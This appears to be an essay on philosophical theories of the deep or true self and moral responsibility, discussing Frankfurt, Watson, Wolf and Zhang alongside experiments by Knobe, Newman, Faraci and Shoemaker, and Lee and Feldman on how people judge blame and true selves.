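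The woman's new conviction may also draw support from an attitude she has long held. Perhaps she has always prided herself on treating people fairly, and finally noticed that she had made an exception. In that case, her rejection of the prejudice fits a deep attitude from the moment she forms it, and the prejudice had conflicted with that attitude all along.

But some people change their opinions long before their reactions. If the woman still flinches when her son brings home a Catholic girlfriend, and her new opinion so far affects only what she says, the prejudice is probably more her own than the opinion for now. She might accept this unwelcome conclusion and decide that she has more work to do.

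If depth doesn't depend on history, it should not matter how someone came to change. Arpaly largely accepts this. *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly's Unprincipled Virtue* (2007) reports that she distinguishes good people who have compulsions to do bad things because they were brainwashed from people who really turn bad through brainwashing. Her example of a real change is Patty Hearst, an heiress whose kidnappers converted her to their cause. Arpaly thinks we are right to hold people responsible for what they do after such a change. Metapsychology's review, *Unprincipled Virtue*, adds that people acquire many beliefs in childhood without exercising self-control, and are still responsible for how those beliefs influence their actions. The whole-self view can therefore count the attitudes of Huxley's conditioned citizens as their own, which Watson had regarded as a problem for his theory and Frankfurt's.

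In other cases, neither attitude can be fully the person's own. Pierpont's faith and his desire for men both seem deep, and they conflict essentially, so each makes the other less integrated. On Frankfurt's 1992 account, there would be no truth about which side an ambivalent Pierpont was on. Arpaly and Schroeder can say that there is a truth about how far each attitude is his, and that one may be more his than the other.

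He built his work and his public life around his faith, and he worked constantly to keep his desire from shaping his life in the same way. The desire's smaller role therefore doesn't prove that it was shallow. Arpaly's test of a concern's depth is how much it takes to stop someone from acting on it, and the effort he needed suggests that the desire was deep.

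## Whether the deep self settles praise and blame

Many philosophers want a theory of the deep self because they hope to use it to determine when people are responsible for what they do. On the usual version of this *deep-self thesis*, a person is responsible for an action if and only if the action expresses their deep self. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, say that for nearly all defenders of the thesis, an action expresses the deep self only if the deep self causes it and the action is in harmony with what the deep self contains. The second condition excludes actions such as Jimmy's taking an aspirin because worrying about his son gave him a headache.

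The thesis is attractive because blaming someone means finding fault with her, and it is hard to see how we could do that if the action did not come from her. It also offers an answer to sceptics who argue that nobody is responsible for anything because we did not create the selves that act. As *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2010) explains, a defender can reply that responsibility requires only the ability to examine and govern our ordinary desires from the standpoint of our deep selves. But we did not create our deep selves either, so the sceptic can raise the same doubt about them.

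### Attributability and accountability

In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), Watson distinguished two senses of "responsible." An action is *attributable* to a person if it shows something good or bad about him and his ends. A person is *accountable* for an action if others may hold him to a demand and respond with resentment or indignation when he fails to meet it.

Suppose a man owns a ladder and never lends it to anyone. His neighbours may think he is mean, and his refusals are good evidence of it, but they have no right to the ladder. If he borrows a neighbour's ladder and won't give it back, she can demand its return and resent him for keeping it.

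Demands raise a question of fairness. It seems unfair to resent someone for failing to do what he had no real chance of doing, but it isn't unfair to notice his cruelty. The deep-self thesis is therefore much more plausible about attributability than about accountability, since an action that expresses a person's deep self shows something about him. In *Bringing the deep self back to the racecourse*, Zhang classes the early theories of Frankfurt and Watson as accounts of accountability, and the more recent ones of Sripada and Shoemaker as accounts of attributability only.

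### Does wanting to do it make it worse?

Frankfurt thinks the willing addict may be responsible for taking the drug, even though he cannot resist his craving, because he wants the craving to move him to act. Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005), in *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, tested whether ordinary people judge similarly. In their story, Bill discovers on holiday that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. Hijackers seize the plane home and order Bill to shoot Frank, and he does. In one version, Bill had already decided to kill Frank and is glad of the chance. In the other, he had decided to forgive the couple, and the order horrifies him.

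The researchers also varied how much the hijackers constrained Bill. In the moderate version, troops have surrounded the plane, the three hijackers are distracted, and Bill might be able to stall or fight back. In the high version, eight hijackers point four machine guns at Bill, and if he refuses, they will kill him, Frank and ten other passengers. Seventy-two students in California each read one version and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Bill was responsible for Frank's death.

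Some philosophers objected that Bill could have refused even at gunpoint. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, with 48 students, which added a version in which the hijackers inject Bill with a drug that makes him obey. He watches his hand raise the gun and fire, and feels like a puppet. The table gives the mean ratings, averaged over both experiments for the first two levels of constraint.

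| | Some chance to resist | At gunpoint | Drugged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill wants to kill Frank | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Bill does not want to | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

In a third experiment, 48 Princeton students rated Bill in a version with no hijackers, where he bought a gun and hunted Frank down. His mean rating was 6.44. They also rated how free he was to do otherwise, and the mean was 6.63 in this version and 1.98 in the drug version.

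Both identification and constraint affected how responsible participants held Bill. They held him more responsible when he wanted to kill Frank, but they did not treat that desire as enough for full responsibility, since they rated him below the midpoint of the scale when he had it but was drugged. The figures for the drug are rough because the second experiment had only about eight students for each version.

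It is also unclear what they were blaming him for. The Bill who wants to kill Frank had planned a murder before the hijackers appeared. At gunpoint, he shoots for revenge, whereas the reluctant Bill can save himself and ten other people by shooting a man who will die anyway. A defender of the deep-self thesis can welcome this difference, because the two killings express different motives.

The drug version is more awkward for the thesis. The willing addict's approval of his craving helps make him take the drug, but Bill's hatred of Frank does not cause the killing. The killing fits his deep self but doesn't come from it, so by Faraci and Shoemaker's definition it doesn't express his deep self. If the difference between 3.25 and 2.25 is real, participants may simply have thought badly of a man who was glad to see his friend die.

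### Wolf's challenge

In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) argued that an action can express someone's deep self without making him responsible. Her example is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo gets a special education, spends his days watching his father at work, and comes to share his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, to torture chambers or to their deaths on a whim. Nobody coerces him, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers with a resounding yes.

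Frankfurt and Watson would both have to say that JoJo's cruelty is his own. But Wolf doubts that he is responsible for it, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently.

Nobody creates their own deep self, so if JoJo were excused because he did not create his, everyone would be excused. Wolf looks instead for something that JoJo lacks and most people have, and finds it in the legal idea of sanity. Under the M'Naghten rule, a defendant is sane if he knows what he is doing and whether it is right or wrong. Wolf defines sanity as a minimal ability to recognise and appreciate the world for what it is, in matters of value as well as fact. On her *sane deep-self view*, a person is responsible only if her desires govern her actions, her deep self governs her desires, and her deep self is sane.

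Sane people did not create themselves, but they can see where their values are mistaken and correct them. Wolf thinks this is the power over ourselves that responsibility requires. She also applies the condition to slaveholders, Nazis and the male chauvinists of an earlier generation. If they could not help having the mistaken values their societies gave them, they were not fully responsible for acting on those values.

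Wolf treats good and bad people differently. Suppose loving parents raised a woman so well that she could not have become cruel, just as JoJo could not have become kind. On Wolf's view, her upbringing does not reduce her responsibility for her kindness, although it shaped her values as thoroughly as JoJo's shaped his. We make a similar distinction about factual beliefs. If someone cannot help believing the truth because she sees the evidence clearly, we do not consider this inability a defect. We do consider it a defect when someone cannot help believing a falsehood because nothing could get him to see the evidence.

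The sanity condition makes responsibility depend partly on the content of a person's values, as well as on how his attitudes are arranged. George believes in racial equality and lives among people who share this belief, so he cannot claim that he could not see what is wrong with discrimination. If Huck overcame his reluctance and handed Jim over, he would have a better excuse, because nearly everyone he knew taught him that this was right. The excuse would be only partial, though, because his sympathy for Jim suggests that he could respond to the reasons against slavery, even if he could not state them.

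Faraci and Shoemaker object that Wolf's condition assumes there are moral facts that sane people can recognise much as they recognise physical facts. I don't think it needs that assumption, because someone who thinks morality depends on what people could reasonably agree to can still say that JoJo is unable to see what they would agree to. Their more serious objection is that JoJo's ignorance that cruelty is wrong doesn't show that he is unable to know it.

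### Experiments on moral ignorance

When Faraci and Shoemaker taught Wolf's paper, they had to exaggerate how isolated JoJo had been before their students stopped resisting her verdict. They then tested three versions of the case at Bowling Green State University, each on 30 students, who rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 to 7. The mean was 5.8 for a dictator whose childhood the story did not mention and 4.77 for a JoJo much like Wolf's. In the third version, JoJo spent a year abroad at 21, where he learned that other leaders value their subjects' lives and so respect them. The mean for this version was 4.93, which was not significantly different from 4.77.

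Faraci and Shoemaker had expected that knowing about other ways to rule would make JoJo more blameworthy. They suggest that participants may have thought a year abroad would have little effect on someone with his upbringing, but that both JoJos had missed plenty of earlier chances to learn better.

Their conclusion that the case gives us no reason to add a sanity condition is too strong. Nobody rated Wolf's JoJo as not blameworthy at all, which counts against the idea that most people would excuse him completely. But his upbringing lowered his mean blame rating by about a point, and Wolf says only that slaveholders are not fully responsible. Participants were also never told that JoJo was unable to learn that cruelty is wrong. If they assumed that he could have learned it, they were not judging the kind of person Wolf had in mind.

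In their 2014 paper on Huck and JoJo, Faraci and Shoemaker compared good and bad actions. Tom, a white racist, sees a black man fall in the street. Tom either spits on him, as his moral beliefs require, or goes against those beliefs and helps him up. In half the versions, Tom grew up in New Orleans, learned there to respect everyone equally, and chose racism as an adult. In the other half, he learned his racism on an isolated island in the Louisiana bayous. They later repeated the study with 307 people online.

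| Tom's upbringing and action | Rating | 2014 mean | Later mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned respect, spits | Blame | 6.68 | 6.6 |
| Learned racism, spits | Blame | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Learned respect, helps | Praise | 4.28 | 4.3 |
| Learned racism, helps | Praise | 5.4 | 4.9 |

Tom's racist upbringing reduced blame for spitting but not praise for helping. Faraci and Shoemaker first explained this by arguing that if Tom's childhood made it harder for him to see how he should treat people, he deserves less blame for failing and more praise for succeeding.

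The later study also asked participants whether Tom's action expressed his true self, "the person he really is deep down inside". A racist upbringing made them less inclined to say this about the spitting, but not about the helping. These answers statistically accounted for part of the pattern in praise and blame. This fits the idea that people assume others are good deep down and therefore attribute Tom's racism to the island rather than to Tom. But the analysis does not establish which judgment came first. Participants might have decided to blame Tom less and, for that reason, said that the spitting did not express his true self.

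A general presumption of goodness also does not easily explain why the Tom who chose racism got so much blame. Faraci and Shoemaker propose instead that observers give people the benefit of the doubt when something outside them could help explain what they did. An isolated childhood could help explain it, but the Tom from New Orleans has no such excuse. Observers may be lenient because they believe that people are good deep down, or only because they lose nothing by being lenient, and the man Tom spat on might be much less forgiving.

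Faraci and Shoemaker acknowledge a gap in the comparison. One version has Tom reject a good upbringing and then do wrong, but none has him reject a racist upbringing and then do right. They also warn that "blame" can mean contempt for someone's character, criticism of his judgment, or anger at his lack of regard for others. A participant who gave JoJo a 5 might have meant that JoJo was cruel, which Wolf could accept, or that his victims could fairly hold him to account, which she doubts.

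### Manipulation and history

JoJo's father took years to shape his son's values, but suppose a surgeon could change someone's values overnight. He secretly operates on a kind nurse while she sleeps, and she wakes up wanting to steal from her patients and wanting this desire to move her. She also thinks that stealing is worthwhile and cares about the money in all the ways Sripada describes. That afternoon, she steals a patient's ring. If all that matters is how her attitudes are arranged now, the theft expresses her deep self just as it would if she had been greedy all her life.

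A defender of the deep-self thesis could accept this as a claim about attributability. The nurse is now a thief, and her patients should hide their valuables. Arpaly says something similar about Patty Hearst. But it seems unfair to resent the nurse on the first afternoon for values that the surgeon gave her and that she has had no chance to question.

Zhang explains this unfairness by adding a condition about the person's history. To be accountable for wrongdoing, a person must have a deep self for which she is responsible. She is responsible for it only if she once had an unimpeded opportunity to develop and exercise an ability to *aspire*, that is, to actively try to become a different sort of person, for example by acquiring new values or rejecting old ones. She need not have used this ability, as long as her failure to use it was her own doing. The surgeon bypassed the nurse's ability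 to assess her values, so the nurse is not responsible for her new deep self, at least for now.

Zhang gives JoJo two siblings with the same upbringing. JoJo is able to aspire, but his indoctrination keeps him from encountering other values more than superficially. His sister Dodo works closely with people from other backgrounds and recognises that their values differ from hers, but never considers changing. His brother Momo does the same work, but the indoctrination kept him from developing the ability to aspire. Zhang holds that only Dodo is fully blameworthy.

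This also gives Zhang a weaker version of Wolf's sanity condition. Dodo does not appreciate that her cruelty is wrong, but she knows that there is a difference between right and wrong and that others draw the line elsewhere. Zhang thinks this is enough if Dodo can also question her own values.

Faraci and Shoemaker's third JoJo resembles Dodo, because he learned during his year abroad that other rulers have different values. Yet participants blamed him about as much as they blamed the JoJo who never left. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, and one year may not be much of an opportunity. Still, the results give no sign that people draw the distinction Zhang relies on.

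The sceptic can ask the same question about Zhang's condition. Dodo is responsible only if her failure to question her values was her own doing, but perhaps her father taught her not to question them. Zhang denies that people must already have been responsible for earlier actions to become responsible for themselves. Zhang holds that responsibility can begin with self-shaping, some of it passive, but leaves a full account of how it begins for later work.

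An unimpeded opportunity is also a demanding requirement. Zhang's examples of what it involves include a stable and healthy household, education, affordable health care and a just society. If people needed all of these to be accountable, very few would be. More plausibly, a poor opportunity reduces accountability by degrees. In *Your Self is Deeper Than You Think* (2023), the dissertation that includes a version of this argument, Zhang says that someone who never had the opportunity is "at least less responsible". This would also fit the ratings for JoJo and Tom, whose upbringings reduced blame without removing it.

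### Blame when nothing deep shows

Zhang also gives up the claim that people are accountable only for actions that express their deep selves. If someone with a stomach ulcer resolves to avoid spicy food and then puts too much pepper on her dinner, she acts against what she deeply values but is still responsible.

Reis-Dennis (2017), in *Responsibility and the shallow self*, argues that people can deserve blame for actions that reveal nothing significant about them. In one example, Johnny has agreed to meet his friend Camila at a bus stop. That morning, she calls to say she will take an earlier bus. Just afterwards, he learns that a relative has had a medical emergency, spends the day on the phone with his family, and forgets the change of plan. Camila is left waiting in the cold.

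Reis-Dennis thinks Camila may reasonably be angry and that Johnny owes her an apology, even if he cares about her as much as a friend should. Even if his forgetting expresses his concern for his relative, that concern is admirable and can hardly be what makes him blameworthy. In another version, Johnny loses track of time watching mildly amusing videos, and we might suspect that he doesn't care much about Camila. Reis-Dennis replies that people who care about their friends sometimes forget them in this way, and that we will misjudge their characters if we insist that every blameworthy lapse reveals a lack of care.

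On his account, we often blame people for what they did to others, such as stranding a friend, rather than for the state of mind behind it. This helps explain why we are angrier with a drunk driver who injures someone than with an equally reckless one who gets home safely.

Reis-Dennis admits that he has no general way to distinguish Johnny's forgetting from a case in which someone slashes Johnny's tyres. Watson's notion of accountability suggests one. Johnny had made a promise and had a fair chance to keep it, which he would not have had if his tyres had been slashed. We can draw this distinction without knowing anything about his deep self. On this view, Johnny is accountable to Camila for his lapse, at least to the extent of owing her an apology, even though the lapse is not attributable to him in Watson's sense.

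One of Reis-Dennis's examples is less convincing. He describes a student who drinks almost to the point of alcohol poisoning and shouts racist and sexist abuse at his friends. The student does not endorse what he says, so his friends' anger is a problem for Frankfurt's and Watson's theories. But Reis-Dennis says the rant expresses desires that are apparently deeply buried, and Arpaly and Schroeder would count those desires as part of the student, however poorly they fit with the rest of him.

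Reis-Dennis's example of two thieves who steal credit card numbers from restaurant customers is a harder case for Arpaly and Schroeder's whole-self view. Neither thief needs the money, and both have done it many times. One feels no conflict. The other is struck each time by the hardship he is about to cause the restaurant's owners and staff, but steals the numbers anyway. Arpaly and Schroeder's principle implies that the second thief is less blameworthy, because his motives are less well integrated. Reis-Dennis suggests that the first may be the worse man while the second deserves the harsher response, since he faced the suffering he was about to cause and went ahead.

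He makes a similar point about praise. Arpaly and Schroeder think that Huck would deserve even more praise if he had no racist beliefs. Reis-Dennis doubts this, because Huck had to choose friendship and compassion over a settled moral judgment. A Huck without prejudice might be a better person, but protecting Jim would be much easier for him. The participants who gave Tom more praise for helping when he had grown up among racists may have had a similar thought.

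## Which side of a conflict people call the true self

Faraci and Shoemaker asked participants whether Tom's spitting expressed the person he really is deep down. Psychologists have asked similar questions about many other characters. In the best-known experiments, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to see whatever they themselves think is morally good as part of another person's true self.

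### Changing for better or worse

In their first experiment, 130 participants each read twelve short descriptions of people who had changed. Four of the changes were good, four were bad and four were neutral, such as a switch between cats and dogs. Every description began with an instruction to imagine someone different from oneself in almost every way. Some participants read that a man named Omar used to mistreat ethnic minorities and now treats them with respect, while others read the reverse. Other items concerned alcoholism, terrorism, business practices, and the conduct of a police officer, a boss, a father and a boyfriend.

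Participants then chose what had caused the change: the person's true self (described as the deepest and most essential aspect of his being), his surface self ("the things that he learned from society or others"), or neither. They also rated from 1 to 9 how true he was now being to his deepest self. On both measures, they connected good changes with the true self more than bad changes.

The two versions of Omar's story mention the same two ways of treating people and differ only in which came last. So if people see his true self more in one version than in the other, the direction of the change must be the reason. The effect was very large. The kind of change accounted for 39% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the choices and 33% in the ratings (partial eta squared = 0.39 and 0.33).

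The researchers had decided for themselves which changes were good. In their second experiment, with 201 participants, they used eight changes that they expected liberals and conservatives to disagree about. Four moved in a conservative direction: from homosexuality to heterosexuality, from atheism to religion, from promiscuity to monogamy, and from a lack of patriotism to patriotism. The other four moved in a liberal direction: from denying global warming to supporting the environment, from sexism to treating the sexes equally, from greed to generosity, and from vandalising abortion clinics to leaving them alone.

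The item about greed, quoted in Autostraddle's *Philosopher Unsure If The True Self Is Gay*, describes a man named Ralph who used to put financial success above everything else and now does a less lucrative job that benefits others. Participants rated how much they agreed that something deep within Ralph had always been calling him to change, "and then this true self emerged". Liberals agreed more with such statements about the liberal changes, and conservatives about the conservative ones. This effect was much smaller (partial eta squared = 0.04).

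Omar and Ralph change over time, but neither was necessarily in conflict with himself. Omar, for example, may have despised minorities without misgivings until he stopped. These experiments therefore do not directly test how people judge someone like Huck or Pierpont, who has two conflicting attitudes at once.

### Mark's belief and Mark's feeling

The third experiment does test this. Each participant read one of two stories about a man named Mark, which Knobe described in a 2013 talk, *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self*.

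In one story, Mark is a secular humanist who travels the world teaching that there is nothing wrong with being gay and coaching people in techniques for overcoming their prejudices. But he feels disgust toward gay people himself, which he openly admits and regards as a personal struggle. In the other story, Mark is an evangelical Christian who teaches that homosexuality is a sin and coaches people in the self-control they need to avoid it. He is attracted to men and is also open about his struggle. His situation is very close to Pierpont's.

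Participants considered whether Mark's belief was part of his true self, then described themselves as liberal or conservative. The table shows which side of Mark each group tended to see as part of his true self.

| Mark's story | His belief | His feeling | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular humanist | Being gay is not wrong | Disgust at gay people | The belief | The feeling |
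| Evangelical Christian | Homosexuality is a sin | Desire for men | The feeling | The belief |

Each group chose Mark's belief in one story and his feeling in the other, and the two groups gave opposite answers. If people had thought that reflection reveals the true self, they would have chosen his belief in both stories, because he has considered it, teaches it to others and rejects the feeling that conflicts with it. If they had thought that impulse does, they would have chosen his disgust in the first story and his desire in the second. In either case, their politics would have made no difference.

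The answers don't fit the idea that each theory is right about one group, with liberals trusting impulse because they admire self-expression and conservatives trusting reflection because they admire self-control. That idea would explain the answers about the evangelical Mark. But liberals tended to see the humanist's tolerance as his true self, and conservatives tended to see his disgust that way, which is the reverse of what it predicts.

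The humanist is therefore essential to the experiment. Practical Ethics describes Knobe's earlier report that the public tends to identify a man like Pierpont with his sexual urges. Most people may accept the impulse answer, or they may see nothing wrong with those urges and simply be choosing the side of him they think is better. We can tell these explanations apart only by asking people about someone whose feeling is the side they disapprove of.

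Knobe concluded that people identify the true self with whichever part of someone they consider morally good. Their judgments would then differ from those implied by Frankfurt's and Watson's theories. In both stories, Mark opposes his feelings and believes what he teaches, so both theories count the belief as his own. Liberals disagree when they judge the evangelical Mark, and conservatives disagree when they judge the humanist Mark.

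Whether an attitude is a belief or a feeling may still matter. Strohminger and colleagues report that people generally tend to regard feelings as closer to the self than less emotional states of mind. Observers may slightly favor feelings but still choose a belief as the true self when they strongly approve of it.

Liberals and conservatives also differ here in where they think the attitudes come from. Many liberals think that people are born with their sexual orientation, which could lead them to place the evangelical's desire in his true self even if they had no moral opinion about it. In Knobe's account, conservatives thought that the evangelical had acquired this desire from other people or from society, and that the humanist had picked up his tolerance from a politically correct culture. They therefore saw the morally worse side as the one that came from outside, and the experiment does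 not establish which of these opinions produced the other.

But the belief that sexual orientation is inborn would not explain what liberals think about the humanist. His tolerance is no more likely to be inborn than his disgust, yet the overwhelming majority of liberals placed the tolerance in his true self. A theory about where sexual desires come from would also be irrelevant to Omar and Ralph.

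A yes to the question about Mark can also be ambiguous. When Knobe tried the humanist story on his audience, the sociologist and physician Nicholas Christakis asked how to answer if both sides were part of the true self. Knobe told him to answer yes, since the question was only about the belief. Someone who answers yes may therefore think that the belief is the real Mark, or that the real Mark is the one in conflict, as Millman thought about Pierpont.

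### A larger replication

In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the first two experiments with 803 Americans recruited online in 2022. They published their plan in advance and had it reviewed. Chambers (2025), who oversaw the review, recorded in *Successfully replicating positive evaluations of our "true selves"* that none of the data existed when the reviewers accepted the plan, so Lee and Feldman could not have chosen their hypotheses to fit the results.

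They kept the stories close to the originals but removed names and sexes, so Omar became "someone" and the father became a parent. Every participant took part in both experiments. The mean true-self rating was 6.81 after good changes, 5.74 after neutral ones and 5.23 after bad ones. Partial eta squared was 0.22, smaller than in the original but still large.

The table shows how many participants chose the true self as the cause of each change. Between 395 and 408 people read each version.

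| Item | After a good change | After a bad change |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 79% | 50% |
| Business practices | 78% | 51% |
| Terrorism | 77% | 46% |
| Parent | 72% | 63% |
| Ethnic minorities | 66% | 56% |
| Alcoholism | 65% | 35% |
| Romantic partner | 63% | 68% |
| Boss | 44% | 59% |

Participants saw the true self more often in a boss who changed for the worse than in one who changed for the better, the reverse of the usual pattern. For the romantic partner, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, as it had been in the original experiment. On the nine-point ratings, both items followed the usual pattern, but the differences were much smaller than for the other six items.

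Participants clearly distinguished the boss's good change from the bad one, rating them 76 and −74 on a scale from −100 (very bad) to 100 (very good). They rated recovery from alcoholism 67 and descent into it −51, the mildest ratings of any item, yet alcoholism produced one of the two biggest differences in how often they chose the true self. Moral approval therefore cannot be the only influence on these choices. Many people think of alcoholism as an illness that takes hold of someone, much as Frankfurt describes his unwilling addict. They may also suspect that a boss who suddenly improves is following instructions from superiors, and that a boss who gets worse has stopped pretending.

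People seem to credit the true self with good changes more than bad ones, without regarding bad changes as especially superficial. Strohminger and colleagues give a common description of the effect when they write that people attribute a man's becoming a deadbeat father to his surface self. But in the replication, 63% of participants chose the true self when a parent became worse. Significantly more people chose the true self than the surface self for four of the eight bad changes, and significantly more chose the surface self only for alcoholism. When Lee and Feldman asked separately how far each change reflected the surface self, the mean rating was 47.4 out of 100 for good changes and 47.6 for bad ones.

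The effect was much larger in the second experiment than in the original, with a partial eta squared of 0.35. The table shows the mean true-self ratings on a nine-point scale, excluding eleven people who chose "other" as their political affiliation.

| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 160 independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

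Liberals and conservatives differed by 1.74 points on the conservative changes but by only 0.54 on the liberal ones. Extreme liberals and extreme conservatives showed the same pattern, with means of 4.34 and 7.03 respectively for the conservative changes, and 6.22 and 5.54 for the liberal ones.

This is probably because several of the liberal changes are hardly partisan. Few conservatives favour greed, and a person can oppose abortion and still think it wrong to vandalise a clinic. Participants rated the change from greed to generosity as leaning liberal, but less so than any of the other three. If conservatives also approve of these changes, they should see the true self in them under the good-true-self effect, and they largely did. The items are therefore a poor measure of how far political disagreement divides people's judgments, and the gap might be wider if all eight changes were as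 contentious as a move from atheism to religion.

Lee and Feldman also asked participants how well each change fitted social norms. People who thought a change fitted those norms gave it slightly higher true-self ratings, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.21. In the first experiment, the choice between true and surface self showed no such connection. Even a weak positive correlation is surprising, because Lee and Feldman had defined the surface self as what a person learned from society. If participants had applied that definition strictly, one would expect them to give lower true-self ratings to changes that fitted the norms. Lee and Feldman think the definition may impose the experimenters' own theory on participants, and suggest that later studies drop it. They also report that some participants wanted to know the characters' motives before judging them.

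The replication left out the third experiment, about Mark. Lee and Feldman explain that it was more complicated and involved religion, which they considered a sensitive and fast-changing subject in the United States. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only their study as a replication of the original paper. So the experiment that most directly sets belief against feeling has less independent support than the other two. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, cites a 2016 paper as evidence of the same political split over the conflicted gay Christian, but three of the 2016 paper's four authors, including Newman and Knobe, also worked on the paper that cites it.

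### Misanthropes and people in other countries

Americans may be unusually optimistic about human nature, and that optimism could explain the effect. To test this, De Freitas and colleagues looked for Americans who think badly of people. They recruited 280 participants online, excluded 18 who failed an attention check, and measured misanthropy with statements such as "You cannot be too careful in your dealing with people."

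Each participant read six stories from the first experiment, either all about improvement or all about decline. Some rated how true the character was now being to his deepest self, and others rated how likely he was to go back to his old ways. The more misanthropic participants were, the more they expected someone who had improved to relapse. But misanthropy made no detectable difference to the true-self ratings. Even among the 39 most misanthropic people who gave true-self ratings, the mean was 5.92 for improvements and 4.10 for declines.

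De Freitas and colleagues call it striking that those who think most human beings are awful still think people are good deep down, but the misanthropy scale hardly shows that its high scorers think this badly of people. Someone may be careful in dealing with others because he expects them to give in to temptation or fear, while still believing they are good underneath. De Freitas and colleagues themselves suggest that misanthropes expect people to fall short of their inner goodness. A better test would use participants who think that kindness is usually a pretence.

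They also compared the United States with Colombia, Singapore and Russia, where earlier research had found that people think of themselves more in terms of their relationships. To check this, they asked participants to complete twenty sentences beginning "I am", and Americans did describe themselves less in terms of relationships. Participants then read twelve stories like those in the first experiment, with local names. After exclusions, 551 people remained.

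In all four countries, participants attributed good changes to the true self more than bad ones, and the size of this difference did not vary significantly between countries. But the countries differed in how many good changes participants attributed to the true self. Out of four, Americans attributed an average of 2.51 and Russians 2.15, while Singaporeans (1.77) and Colombians (1.68) attributed fewer than half on average.

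This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to the United States, but it does not show that the effect is universal. The Russian, Colombian and Singaporean participants came from public universities, and their average age was between 21 and 25. In Singapore, 68 of the 170 participants failed the attention check. The researchers recommend testing more countries and small-scale societies, such as hunter-gatherers.

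As Strohminger and colleagues point out, if people everywhere see what they find good as part of a person's true self, people in cultures with different moral views should disagree about who someone really is. Two communities that disagreed about homosexuality would disagree about Mark's true self, just as American liberals and conservatives do.

### Moral traits and remaining the same person

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Strohminger and Nichols asked the related question of what a person could lose and still be the same person. When participants imagined a soul moving from one body to another, they judged its moral traits the most likely to survive the move. They also said that a change in someone's moral character would do more to make him a different person than a change in memory, perception or preferences. Lee and Feldman cite a successful replication by Wong and Feldman (2019).

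Strohminger and Nichols also ran the study in which families judged how much patients with one of three neurodegenerative diseases had changed. Families saw more change in patients with frontotemporal dementia, but this might not be due to the disease's effect on moral capacities, so the researchers also compared patients who had the same disease. Christy (2016) reports that for all three diseases, perceived change in moral character was the strongest predictor of perceived change in identity.

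This evidence comes from people who knew the patients and were describing real changes, so it is a valuable addition to stories about strangers. But it concerns what makes someone the person he is, and would not settle a conflict like Huck's, because his conscience and his loyalty to Jim are both moral attitudes. Someone who thinks morality is central to identity still has to decide which of the two is really Huck's own.

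The importance of moral traits does not show that people see the true self as good. A cruel man's cruelty is also part of his moral character, and his family might say he was no longer himself if a stroke made him gentle. Strohminger and colleagues cite separate evidence that people see the true self as good, including a 2016 study by Tobia in which people thought moral improvement disrupted someone's identity less than moral decline did. They add that positive traits seem more likely to count as part of the true self whether or not they are moral. If so, the good-true-self effect may extend beyond moral goodness.

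### One's own true self and other people's

People usually judge themselves more generously than they judge others. They overestimate their own abilities, think they are more virtuous than average, and are quick to blame other people's bad behaviour on their character. Strohminger and colleagues claim that this asymmetry disappears when people judge true selves, because they regard other people's true selves as good too.

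Lee and Feldman tested this more directly at the end of their replication. They asked all 803 participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how morally good and how morally bad their own true self was, and then asked the same about the average person.

| | Morally good | Morally bad |
|---|---|---|
| One's own true self | 82.8 | 15.0 |
| The average person's true self | 71.8 | 27.2 |

Participants rated both their own true selves and other people's as much more good than bad, so Strohminger and colleagues are right that the favourable view extends to others. But their claim that no asymmetry appears is too strong, because participants rated their own true selves 11 points higher on goodness and 12 points lower on badness.

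The comparison with "the average person" may exaggerate the difference, because the average person is not a specific individual. A participant might think as highly of her sister's true self, or even a named stranger's, as of her own. Most of the experiments describe a particular individual, such as Omar or Mark, and do not ask participants to imagine themselves in that situation. A fairer test would describe one conflict and ask some participants which side would be their own true self and others which side would be someone else's.

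These general opinions also only weakly predict how a person will judge a particular case. Someone can believe that people are good at heart and still think a certain boss's recent kindness is an act. Participants who thought more highly of the average person's true self gave higher true-self ratings to good changes, but the correlation was only 0.28, and it was 0.12 when they had to choose between the true and surface selves.

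### Bad true selves

Many participants attributed bad changes to the true self, so people can evidently think of someone as bad deep down. They also disagree more about bad changes than about good ones. In the replication, the true-self ratings had a standard deviation of 1.96 for bad changes and 1.37 for good ones.

Experimenters can also tell participants outright that someone's true self is bad. Newman and colleagues did this in the paper that contains George's case, where they link beliefs about true selves to judgments about valuing, happiness, weakness of will and blame. In their 2017 review, Strohminger and colleagues describe this as the only manipulation that had so far removed the tendency to see the true self as good. Even then, participants saw the character's true self as bad less strongly than people see a true self as good when told nothing about it.

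They suggest that there may also be individual exceptions, such as psychopaths, who might seem deeply flawed to everyone but themselves, and people with depression, who might seem deeply flawed only to themselves. If the suggestion about depression is right, a depressed woman and her friends could disagree about who she really is even though they share moral values.

Disliking a group does not seem to be enough to produce an exception. *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* cites evidence that people see even members of groups they dislike and distrust as fundamentally good. It also describes research in which liberals and conservatives explained their opponents' ideology more by environment than by choice. This fits the idea that they see their opponents as good people who have been led astray. But attributing an opinion to environment is also an easy way to dismiss it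 without answering it, and someone who says a neighbour votes a certain way only because of where she grew up need not have any view of her true self.

The result may also depend on whether people judge an individual or a category. De Freitas and colleagues note that people often attribute bad essences to groups they dislike, such as Arab immigrants, but tend to attribute a good essence to an individual member whose name they know. Someone who thinks badly of immigrants in general could still believe that one of them, Jafri, is good at heart.

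## How true-self judgments change what people say others value

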